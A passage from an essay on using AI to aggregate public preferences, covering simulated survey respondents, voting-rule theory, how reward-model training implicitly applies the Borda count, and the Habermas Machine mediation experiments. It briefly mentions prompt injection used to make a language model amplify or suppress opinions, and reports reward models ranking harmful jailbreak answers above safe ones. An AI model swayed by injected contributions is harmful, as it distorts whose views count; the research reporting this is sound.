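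Interviews are expensive, so other researchers use answers that people have already given. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built simulated individuals from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 500 people and 183 questions that the models had not seen. The best version was right 78.8% of the time, and its answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the real ones. It was chosen from 60 combinations of model, method and amount of information, so its scores would tend to be a little lower on new questions. Accuracy also depends on how predictable the questions are. If three quarters of Germans give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer is right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals.

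*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) tests how much a personal record adds by comparing two agents for the same person. One receives seven facts, such as age, country and income, and the other also receives about 175 of the person's own survey answers. Because the people are the same in both conditions, a difference in accuracy has to come from the extra information.

The errors can be quite small for population averages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average error of 0.0449 on held-out survey questions, which means that about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. This error was 12% lower than the 0.0509 of a conventional statistical model. The system needed no interviews or individual records. But the held-out questions came from families of surveys used in its training, and a government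 would most want predictions about questions that nobody has asked before.

Matching the totals is also a weaker achievement than it sounds. Suppose half of a town wants lower taxes and half wants a swimming pool, and these are different people. A simulated town could get both totals right while making them the same people, who want the pool and the tax cut together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this error with two American surveys of 2,594 and 5,453 people. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

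$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}.$$

The numerator is the distance within which 95% of the real people (H) have a simulated neighbour (G), and the denominator is the distance within which 95% of them have another real person as a neighbour. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a second sample of real people would be.

Six language models, working from descriptions such as a person's sex and age, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the first survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the second, where lower scores mean more realistic simulated people. A crude baseline did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25, even though it drew each answer separately from the real distribution and ignored any connection between a person's answers. A statistical model that also took account of which pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both baselines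 had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Stronger language models and longer answer histories brought some scores close to the crude baseline or below it, but no setting beat the statistical model.

Kumagae and Kaneko found that some models produced simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, while others produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports milder clustering, with averages close to the human ones but less variation from person to person. *Conditional Endorsement* also cites research in which models understated the differences within the identity groups they were supposed to represent. Losing this variation might change few majority decisions, but a machine designed to protect minorities would have trouble finding them.

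### When a good score gives a bad result

Individual accuracy and collective accuracy can come apart in both directions. Let p be the share of people who favour a plan, a the share of supporters whom the machine takes for opponents, and b the share of opponents whom it takes for supporters. The machine will then report support of

$$\hat{p} = p(1 - a) + (1 - p)b.$$

A machine can predict most people's views correctly and still get a majority decision wrong if its errors on the two sides don't cancel. Suppose 52% of people support a plan, and the machine misreads 25% of supporters and 15% of opponents. It gets about 80% of people right, which is as good as the best studies above, but it reports 46% support and the plan fails. A machine that assigned "yes" at random to 52 people in every 100 would get only about half of them right, but the plan would pass, as it should. The lower accuracy for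 conservatives in the Brazilian study is therefore more worrying than the overall figure. Even when the errors cancel and the total is correct, someone counted as supporting a plan she opposes still has reason to complain that the machine misrepresented her.

A machine can also accurately predict views that a person would give up after some thought. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue at first favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others. When he had to write down a rule, he decided that size should not matter. After the rule-writing session, thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the researchers could retrain their models. If their first answers had gone straight into a voting machine, they would not have had this chance to revise them.

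Another participant chose his handwritten rule over his learned model, even though the rule matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. Accuracy is usually measured against those same answers, so it can't show whether he was wrong to distrust them. The method of asking also affected what people thought about. Many found the comparisons emotional, while the volunteer who changed his mind about size called rule-writing "robotic". It isn't obvious which state of mind a machine should predict.

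Fake participants are a more practical problem. *The Synthetic Public* (Feofanov, 2026) describes how bots and hired accounts imitate grassroots support, and any open website that collects preferences is vulnerable to this. Suppose 27 fake accounts had joined the 267 volunteers in Brazil, made as many comparisons as everyone else, and always chosen one proposal that had been winning 50% of its comparisons. Its win rate would have risen to nearly 55%. The damage can be worse if a model is trained on the data. If a bot claims to be a conservative farmer, its votes can distort the model's predictions about real conservative farmers. Gudiño-Rosero also studies prompt injection, in which an attacker words a contribution so that a language model amplifies some opinions or suppresses others. Checking identities would keep out many of the fakes, but it would also exclude people without identity documents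 and make it easier to link opinions to names.

### What people say and what others infer

Feofanov argues that simulated voters cannot legitimately express the political will of real ones, however well they predict it. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity makes a related objection to inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview published by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, he criticises what he calls a "democracy of recommendations", which would apply the methods of Amazon's recommendation system to politics and work out what people "really" want from their digital footprints. He thinks this misunderstands preferences, which depend on what people say they want, because it replaces their explicit will with "the implicit will of the consumer".

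A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may vote for a tobacco tax because he wishes he could stop. A machine that looked only at his purchases would conclude that he wants cheaper cigarettes. Similarly, someone who drives to work may want the town to build a tram. People spend their own money, for their own purposes, on the options available now, but they vote on which options everyone should have.

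Elections also give limited information about what people want. Gudiño and colleagues point out that parties offer bundles of proposals, and a voter may not find one that suits them. A ballot with two candidates lets a citizen make one choice every few years, while the volunteers in Brazil made about 33 each in a single experiment. It is also easy for people to say they would take the bus if it ran more often, and their behaviour can be better evidence of whether they will.

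But the reply doesn't justify inferring people's preferences from their shopping. Like votes in elections, the 33 comparisons and the statements on Polis are explicit answers to political questions, so the fact that elections reveal little about what people want is a reason to ask them more questions. Behaviour that shows whether people will take the bus helps in deciding how many buses to run, but it doesn't show whether they want to pay for buses that other people use. Innerarity doesn't claim that explicit preferences are enough either, since he thinks that merely adding up interests often produces poor results.

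Predicted votes fall between the two sides of this dispute, because the machine infers them from people's explicit choices. The simplest way to satisfy Innerarity would be to show people each vote before the machine casts it and let them change it. Checking the votes would then take some of the attention that the machine was supposed to save them. If people rarely changed a vote, this would be as hard to interpret as the Polish clerks' low override rate.

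## How could a machine weigh preferences that conflict?

Suppose a machine has correctly learned what everyone in a small town wants. It still has to turn their conflicting wishes into one decision. The town has 100 residents and can afford only one of three proposals: a park, a bus line or a swimming pool. The residents rate each proposal from 0 to 10.

| | Park | Bus line | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
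| 35 park supporters | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 33 bus supporters | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 32 pool supporters | 6 | 3 | 10 |

The machine could compare two proposals at a time and follow the majority. The park beats the bus line by 67 votes to 33, because the park and pool supporters both prefer it. The bus line beats the pool by 68 to 32. But the pool beats the park by 65 to 35, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, even though every resident's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

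A knockout contest would hide the cycle without removing it, and whoever set the order of the votes would decide what the town builds. If the town votes on the park against the bus line and then puts the winner up against the pool, the pool wins. If it starts with the bus line against the pool, the park wins, and if it starts with the pool against the park, the bus line wins.

### Six rules and three winners

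Other rules give each proposal a score and choose the highest. In this table, $u_i(x)$ is resident i's rating of proposal x.

| Rule | Score of proposal x | Park | Bus line | Pool | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $\#\{i : x \text{ is } i\text{'s favourite}\}$ | 35 | 33 | 32 | Park |
| Borda count | $\sum_i \#\{y : i \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } y\}$ | 102 | 101 | 97 | Park |
| Sum of ratings | $\sum_i u_i(x)$ | 542 | 741 | 724 | Bus line |
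| Median rating | middle value of $u_i(x)$ | 6 | 9 | 8 | Bus line |
| Worst-off resident | $\min_i u_i(x)$ | 0 | 3 | 4 | Pool |
| Product of ratings | $\left(\prod_i u_i(x)\right)^{1/100}$ | 0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | Pool |

Plurality counts only first choices, so it ignores the fact that 33 residents rate the park 0. The Borda count uses whole rankings, giving a proposal a point each time a resident ranks another below it. Adding up ratings lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, so the bus line wins although the pool supporters rate it 3. The worst-off rule compares only the lowest ratings, so the pool wins with a 4 against the bus line's 3, even though the park supporters each rate the pool five points lower than the bus line. Multiplying the ratings is a compromise between adding them and protecting the worst-off, since one very low rating greatly reduces the product.

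As with the library window, a machine could rationally maximise any one of these scores, and the winner depends on which one.

### What Arrow proved

It is natural to hope that some cleverer rule would avoid this. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits how far the hope can go. He considered rules that receive one ranking of the options from each person, possibly with ties, and nothing about how strongly anyone feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule:

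- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x strictly above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.
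- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the town's cycle shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails the independence condition. Suppose six bus supporters come to prefer the pool to the bus line. The pool's score rises from 97 to 103 while the park's stays at 102, so the town builds the pool instead of the park, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition, which is one reason it matters so much who draws up the list of options.

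Independence is probably the condition to give up. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has argued that it relies on two senses of "irrelevant". In a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore in the American election of 2000, the condition excludes what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, but it also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Relaxing the social ordering condition is less promising. Allan Gibbard found that if ties need not be consistent with one another and the other conditions are kept, each member of some group has a veto.

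A machine could also do without the unrestricted domain if the question were simpler. Suppose the town has already chosen a park and only has to decide how much to spend on it. Each resident has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, pairwise majorities then never form a cycle, and the amount that the middle voter wants wins. The park, the bus line and the pool can't be placed on a scale in this way, because the option in the middle would be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is some group's last choice.

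The theorem concerns a rule that must handle every possible set of rankings, and many actual sets contain no cycle. William Riker and others therefore go too far when they conclude from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. But the designers of a machine-government must choose a rule before they know which preferences it will be applied to, so they have to decide which of the theorem's conditions the rule may break.

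### When it pays to lie

So far the residents have rated the proposals honestly. If the machine adds up ratings, six pool supporters can make the pool win by lowering their rating of the bus line from 3 to 0, which leaves the bus line with 723 points and the pool with 724. A single park supporter can then make the bus line win again by giving the pool a 0 instead of an honest 4. The worst-off rule is even easier to exploit. One park supporter who gives the pool a 0 makes the bus line the winner, since the bus line's lowest rating is still 3.

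The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, generalises the problem. It covers deterministic rules, which always return the same winner for the same rankings. Shah states in *CSC304 L15*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, that no deterministic rule for choosing among three or more options can be strategyproof, onto and nondictatorial at once. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting her ranking. It is onto if every option wins under some set of rankings. It is nondictatorial if no single voter's favourite always wins.

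Each property is easy to have without the others. If the machine always builds the park, nobody has a reason to lie, but the bus line and the pool can never win. If it always builds whatever the mayor likes best, the mayor has no reason to lie, but nobody else's answer matters. Ratings don't help, because they only give people more ways to misreport.

A machine that uses chance instead of a deterministic rule can remove any reason to lie. It could draw one resident at random and build her favourite project. The park would then have a 35% chance of being built, the bus line 33% and the pool 32%. But the draw could pick a project that 99 residents hate, and a town might reasonably accept some lying to avoid that.

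When critics objected that voters could manipulate his rule, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied that he meant it for honest people. Ramon Lull, who had proposed the same method in the thirteenth century, wanted voters to swear an oath first. In practice, voters can benefit from lying less often than the theorem may suggest, because they have to know roughly what everyone else will report and the result has to be close. A personal software agent that predicted other people's votes well would make these opportunities easier to find.

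More computing power can't get around either theorem, because both concern which rules can exist. The arithmetic for 100 people and three options is already trivial. Better knowledge of people's preferences doesn't get around Arrow's theorem either, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows every ranking perfectly. Nor does it prevent lying. Even if a machine infers preferences from behaviour instead of asking, people can change their behaviour to misrepresent what they want.

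### Is one person's 8 the same as another's?

Adding up ratings seems to escape Arrow's theorem, because the sum always produces a ranking and the order of the park and the pool depends only on their ratings. Arrow excluded ratings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

Suppose the pool supporters are reserved people, and each point they give stands for 8% more satisfaction than a point from anybody else. After the machine corrects for this, the bus line has about 748.7 points and the pool about 749.6, so the pool wins. The ratings alone can't show whether the correction is right. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even when the strength of each person's preferences is measured, an impossibility like Arrow's remains unless those strengths can be compared between people.

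The machine could stretch everyone's ratings so that each person's lowest is 0 and highest is 10. The bus line still has the largest sum, with about 622 points against 584 for the pool and 487 for the park. However, each proposal now has a group that rates it 0, so the worst-off rule can't choose between them. Stretching also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters as much to a resident who barely cares as to one who will lose her job without a bus.

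To avoid adding up satisfaction, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option with words such as "good" or "poor", and that the option with the highest middle grade should win. This method meets Arrow's conditions when they are reworded for grades, and Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left out such possibilities. But voters must share what Balinski and Laraki call a common language of grades. If one resident's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and then a theorem much like Arrow's applies.

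Refusing to compare people also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is rich, and Paul, who is starving. Taking a little from Peter to feed Paul pleases Paul and displeases Peter. Taking from Peter to give to Paul would have the same effect if Paul were rich and Peter were starving. A machine that considered only who prefers what would have to judge the two transfers alike.

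Most people would find that absurd. They compare people's satisfaction all the time, for instance when they give up a seat to someone on crutches, so it's hard to believe that such comparisons are meaningless. A rough comparison is enough to decide who gets the seat, but the result in the town depends on whether the correction for reserved people is 7% or 8%. A machine needs an exact rate, and a person has to supply it or approve a method for estimating it.

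### Sharing a budget

When a town can afford several projects, a rule can give each group a share. Suppose the 100 residents have 100 units of money. Sixty of them back three projects that cost 30 each, and the other forty back one project that costs 40. If the town funds projects in order of votes, it pays for the three popular ones, which cost 90 in total. The remaining 10 isn't enough for the fourth, so forty residents get no project they backed.

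The method of equal shares works differently. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) traces it to work by Peters and Skowron in 2020, which they extended to budgets with Pierczyński a year later, and some cities have since used it. The machine gives each resident an equal part of the budget, on paper, and supporters of a project pool their parts to buy it. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) gives the payment formula. If $N_t$ is the set of people who back project t, and $b_i$ is what person i has left, the machine finds the charge ρ at which the supporters can just cover the cost:

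$$\sum_{i \in N_t} \min(b_i, \rho) = \text{cost}(t).$$

It then buys the project with the lowest ρ, deducts the payments, and repeats until no group can afford anything more.

Here everyone starts with 1 unit. Each of the three popular projects would cost its sixty supporters 0.5 units apiece, and the fourth project would cost its forty supporters 1 unit apiece. The machine first funds two popular projects, which uses up the majority's money, and then funds the fourth project with the minority's money. The town has spent exactly 100 units on two of the majority's three projects and the minority's only one.

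The result meets a standard called extended justified representation. As *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines it, a group S that makes up a large enough part of the n voters to pay for a set of projects T, so that

$$\frac{|S|}{n} \geq \frac{\text{cost}(T)}{\text{budget}},$$

and whose members all approve every project in T, must contain at least one person who approves at least as many funded projects as there are in T. The forty residents are entitled to their project by this standard, and the sixty are entitled to two of theirs. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it promises this much to only one member of the group.

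The method can also leave much of the budget unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real participatory budgeting elections it allocates only 45% of the budget on average, so towns have to add a second rule for the remainder. That rule can determine whether a minority gets anything. If the minority's project cost 41 instead of 40, its supporters would be one unit short, and the machine would buy two of the majority's projects and have 40 left over. Spending the remainder by vote count would then pay for the majority's third project, and the forty residents would again get nothing.

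Proportionality can mean satisfying fewer wishes in total. Funding by vote count gives each of sixty people three projects they like, for a total of 180 satisfied wishes, while equal shares satisfies 160. A person who wants to satisfy as many wishes as possible can therefore reasonably object to equal shares. The method also can't help the town choose between a park, a bus line and a pool, because the town can afford only one. Over several years, though, it could apply the same idea by letting groups take turns.

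### The voting rule inside AI training

Unlike a town that knowingly chooses one of these rules for its machine, developers of AI systems often combine conflicting preferences without describing it as voting. To train a chatbot, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. The developers pool these judgments to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

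As in virtual democracy, the usual method turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response y to response z:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

This makes sense if everyone has the same underlying standard and sometimes slips. When people really disagree, the fitting procedure has to settle the disagreement somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it does so by the Borda count. In the ideal case, with unlimited data and a free score for every response, the best-fitting scores satisfy

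$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

for each response y. The right-hand side adds up the shares of people who prefer y to each alternative, which is the Borda count in another form. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

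If the town's residents compared random pairs of proposals, the park would win 51% of its comparisons, the bus line 50.5% and the pool 48.5%. A reward model fitted to their answers would rank the park first, though no one had decided to use the Borda count. The gaps are tiny, but Halpern and colleagues note that later training can magnify them. A system trained hard enough to get high scores could recommend the park almost every time.

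Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on pooled judgments teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. That is slightly more convenient for the majority but may leave poorer students without information they need to afford college. The judgments do not record how much is at stake for each rater. The researchers also prove that no method can reliably recover average satisfaction from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

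They also tested the effect on real data that combined two standards. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. The researchers then had a model estimate a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the pessimistic end of the range, which is close in spirit to the worst-off rule. The rate fell to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy about helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The data had not changed,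 so the improvement came from combining the judgments differently.

A decision that seems technical can replace one voting rule with another. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers keep only the majority's answer to each comparison before they fit the model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the town, each proposal wins one contest, so the park's narrow lead becomes a three-way tie.

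Near-copies also distort the Borda count. If the town's list gains a second bus line, with a slightly worse route that everyone ranks just below the first, the original bus line beats one more proposal on every ballot. Its score rises to 201, against 169 for the park, and it wins. Chatbots produce many near-copies because they can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, showed that standard training has this weakness. They proposed giving less weight to responses in crowded regions, which requires someone to decide which responses count as similar.

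A reward model can even contradict a unanimous judgment. It must score responses it has never seen, so it relies on their features, much as the voting models described earlier scored a plan by its hectares and parking spaces. Research from 2024, discussed in the survey, proved that fitting one set of weights to all comparisons can give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred. This extreme case violates the weak Pareto condition, which nearly every voting rule meets.

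Some researchers have recently tried to keep the disagreement instead of compressing it into one score. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues connected AI training with an older idea called the maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the town, it gives the park a 36% chance, the bus line 30% and the pool 34%. Gölz and colleagues studied the worst-case ratio between the best average satisfaction a system could have achieved and the average it does achieve. When each person contributes one comparison, the maximal lottery's ratio is as low as any rule's can be, apart from minor terms, and the ratio for standard training is at least about twice as large.

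Also in 2025, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed training several reward models whose combined choices match the split among the raters. A chatbot using these models can give different answers on different occasions. But a town must either build a swimming pool or not, so much of this research carries over to machine-government only where decisions repeat or money can be divided.

Governments may learn much more by asking each person for two comparisons instead of one. Suppose one plan gives everybody a satisfaction of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worse-off would choose the first. With only one comparison per person, a machine can't tell whether everyone is indifferent between two options or people are bitterly divided. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough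 to work out what types of voter there are and how common each type is.

If a government used a language model to weigh its citizens' opinions, the model would already have been trained this way. What it treats as a reasonable compromise would depend partly on who the raters were and how the developers combined their judgments. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use voting theory to decide which people give feedback, what they are asked and how to combine their answers. Doing so would at least make the rule for combining answers visible.

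### Choosing the rule

The theory describes what each rule does but not what a town should want, so it can't choose the rule by itself. The residents could vote on the rule, but if they already know the ratings, they will judge each rule by the project it would select. Their votes would then form the same cycle among the rules as among the projects. Plurality, which selects the park, beats the sum of ratings, which selects the bus line, by 67 votes to 33. The sum beats the worst-off rule, which selects the pool, by 68 to 32, and the worst-off rule beats plurality by 65 to 35.

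People could agree on a rule before anyone knows who will gain from it. That would be fairer, but they would still have to decide how far to protect a minority, and whether a large benefit to a few people outweighs a small loss to many. These are ordinary political disagreements, and an engineer who keeps the machine's default settings takes a side in them, usually without being asked to.

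## How could a machine turn many opinions into one proposal?

The voting rules in the last section could choose among a park, a bus line and a pool, but they could not suggest a smaller park with a bus stop at its gate. A large language model can read what residents have written and draft an option that nobody submitted, a job people usually leave to a negotiator or a committee chair.

Unlike a machine that only counts preferences, a machine that writes a new proposal has no rankings of it to work from, so it has to ask people again or predict what they would think of it. The best-known system of this kind does both.

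### The Habermas Machine, stage by stage

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another. The machine's name refers to Habermas's idea that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

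Suppose the three readers in the library use the machine to decide whether the window should be open. Each first writes a short opinion. Ada wants the window open because the air is stale. Ben sits in the draught and wants it shut. Cleo likes fresh air but doesn't want insects flying in once the lamps are on.

A language model reads the three opinions and writes candidate statements for the group. The real system writes 16, but four are enough here:

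- A: The window should stay open, because everybody works better in fresh air.
- B: The window should stay shut, because of the draught and the insects.
- C: The window should be open for ten minutes every hour until dusk, and then stay shut.
- D: People feel differently about the window, and all their views deserve respect.

A second, smaller model then uses what each reader wrote to predict how much that reader would agree with each statement. It learned this from earlier participants' rankings, through the same kind of formula that developers use to train chatbots on pairs of responses. The machine turns these predictions into a predicted ranking for each reader.

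| Reader | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ada | A, C, D, B |
| Ben | B, C, D, A |
| Cleo | C, B, D, A |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. In pairwise contests, however, C beats A and B by two votes to one and D by three to none, so C wins. The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. If the victories form a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. In the town, the park's chain to the pool runs through the bus line, and its narrowest victory has 67 votes. The pool beats the park directly with only 65 votes, so the park wins. The Schulze method also prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all the candidates.

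A single wrong prediction can change the result. If the model inferred from Cleo's remark about insects that she would rather have the window shut all day, it would rank B first for her, and B would beat every other statement by two votes to one.

The experiments included a check on this. The machine repeated its internal election several times to produce several statements, which the participants then ranked themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner from their rankings. Next, everybody wrote a critique of the winning statement. Ben might write that ten minutes is fine if somebody warns him first. The machine used the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to write new candidates, and the participants ranked the revised statements too. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised winner.

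### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The groups spent about 15 minutes on each public policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, about 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions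 or whether they included the minority's view.

A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs is respectable, but we can't infer much from it about how the machine would compare with a professional mediator who can ask questions. The human mediators also had no critique stage. Groups preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases, so the stages of the process may matter more than who runs them. In a separate experiment with 245 people, participants ranked revisions that used their critiques above new statements written without them, so they weren't simply favouring whatever came last.

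The process also changed people's minds. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average rose by about eight points, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from having any mediator, human or machine.

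### What happened to minority views

To see whose views went into a statement, the researchers converted the texts into lists of numbers and placed each one on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then looked for the weight w that best fitted

$$\text{statement} = w \cdot \text{minority opinions} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{majority opinions}.$$

Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. The first statements seem to have appealed to the majority, and the revised statements then moved towards the minority in response to its critiques.

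This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore dissenters, although the measure is rough. A text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed. Participants' own opinions also shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The minority could therefore have more than a proportional share of the wording and still lose supporters.

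The extra weight could also reward people for complaining. The system assumes that participants say what they think. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, warns that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. Ben could falsely claim, for example, that the draught makes him ill. Participants in the experiments had little reason to do this, because the resulting statement didn't change anything.

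### A virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, the researchers repeated the process with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, had recruited them to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Unlike a conventional assembly, this one did not hear from experts.

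The main results held up. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether opinion moved the same way in separate groups. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change.

If a government had bound itself to follow the assembly's majority, the process would have reversed the decision on asylum. Supporters of deliberation would call this a success, because people had thought about the question and heard other views. A critic could reply that the only account of those views came from a machine. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved. That is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered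 only how far a statement leaned towards "agree" or "disagree". A statement could also influence people through the considerations it leaves out.

### Criticisms and successors

The machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group may get a well-written statement that repeats its mistakes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out two further gaps. Apart from a rule against exact duplicates, nothing in the system ensured that the candidate statements covered the group's range of views. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so the internal election could misrepresent them even if it counts every predicted vote equally.

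The same essay proposes a way to include many more people. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over feeding a thousand opinions to a model at once. But as with electoral districts, a minority could decide the outcome. If six out of ten were enough at each level, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 suitably placed residents could determine the result for all 1,000.

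Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that the Habermas Machine can scale, partly because they think it needs a separate model for each participant. That objection seems mistaken, since Tessler and colleagues describe one shared model that takes each person's opinion as input. But it is still unknown how much worse a statement gets when it has to cover thousands of people, and it could easily end up like statement D, which nobody objects to but which settles nothing.

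Revel and Pénigaud prefer a simpler tool they call an AI Reflector. A language model would question each person about their opinion, offering facts and opposing arguments, and then summarise where the group agrees and where it can't. It would not necessarily predict any votes. People could develop their views before the machine used them, but outsiders would lose the one step they can examine, because a free summary contains nothing as definite to check as a predicted ranking, which can be compared with the person's real one.

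*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. People who meet can come to trust one another, which may help them later carry out what they agreed. Private mediation, though, lets a shy person disagree without facing anybody. Which advantage matters more probably depends on whether the participants will have to live together afterwards.

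### Five statements instead of one

Some disagreements leave no single statement that everyone could honestly support. *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues, therefore describes how to produce a short list of statements that represents the groups in a divided population in proportion to their size.

The method puts two kinds of question to a language model. A discriminative query asks how well a given statement would represent a given person. A generative query asks for a new statement that does as well as possible for a set of people S:

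$$\text{GEN}(S, r) = \arg\max_{\alpha} \; \max_{(r)} \{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}.$$

Here $u_i(\alpha)$ is how well statement α represents person i, and the inner expression is the r-th highest of these values. If r is 1, the machine writes the perfect statement for one person. If r is the size of the whole group, it tries to improve the statement for whoever likes it least, and the result is a lowest common denominator.

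Suppose a machine must write five statements to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. It starts with one statement, which it assigns to the 20 people who like it best. It chooses this statement so that the least satisfied of those 20 likes it as much as possible. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

This procedure guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people share a statement that they would all rate at 8 or more out of 10, at least one of them will be assigned a statement that they rate at 8 or more. To see why, take the first round in which the machine assigns a statement to any member of this group. The whole group was still unassigned when that round began, so their shared statement was available, and its 20th most satisfied person would have rated it at least 8.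 The machine chooses the statement whose 20th most satisfied person gives it the highest rating, so everyone assigned a statement in that round, including the member of the group, rates it at 8 or more.

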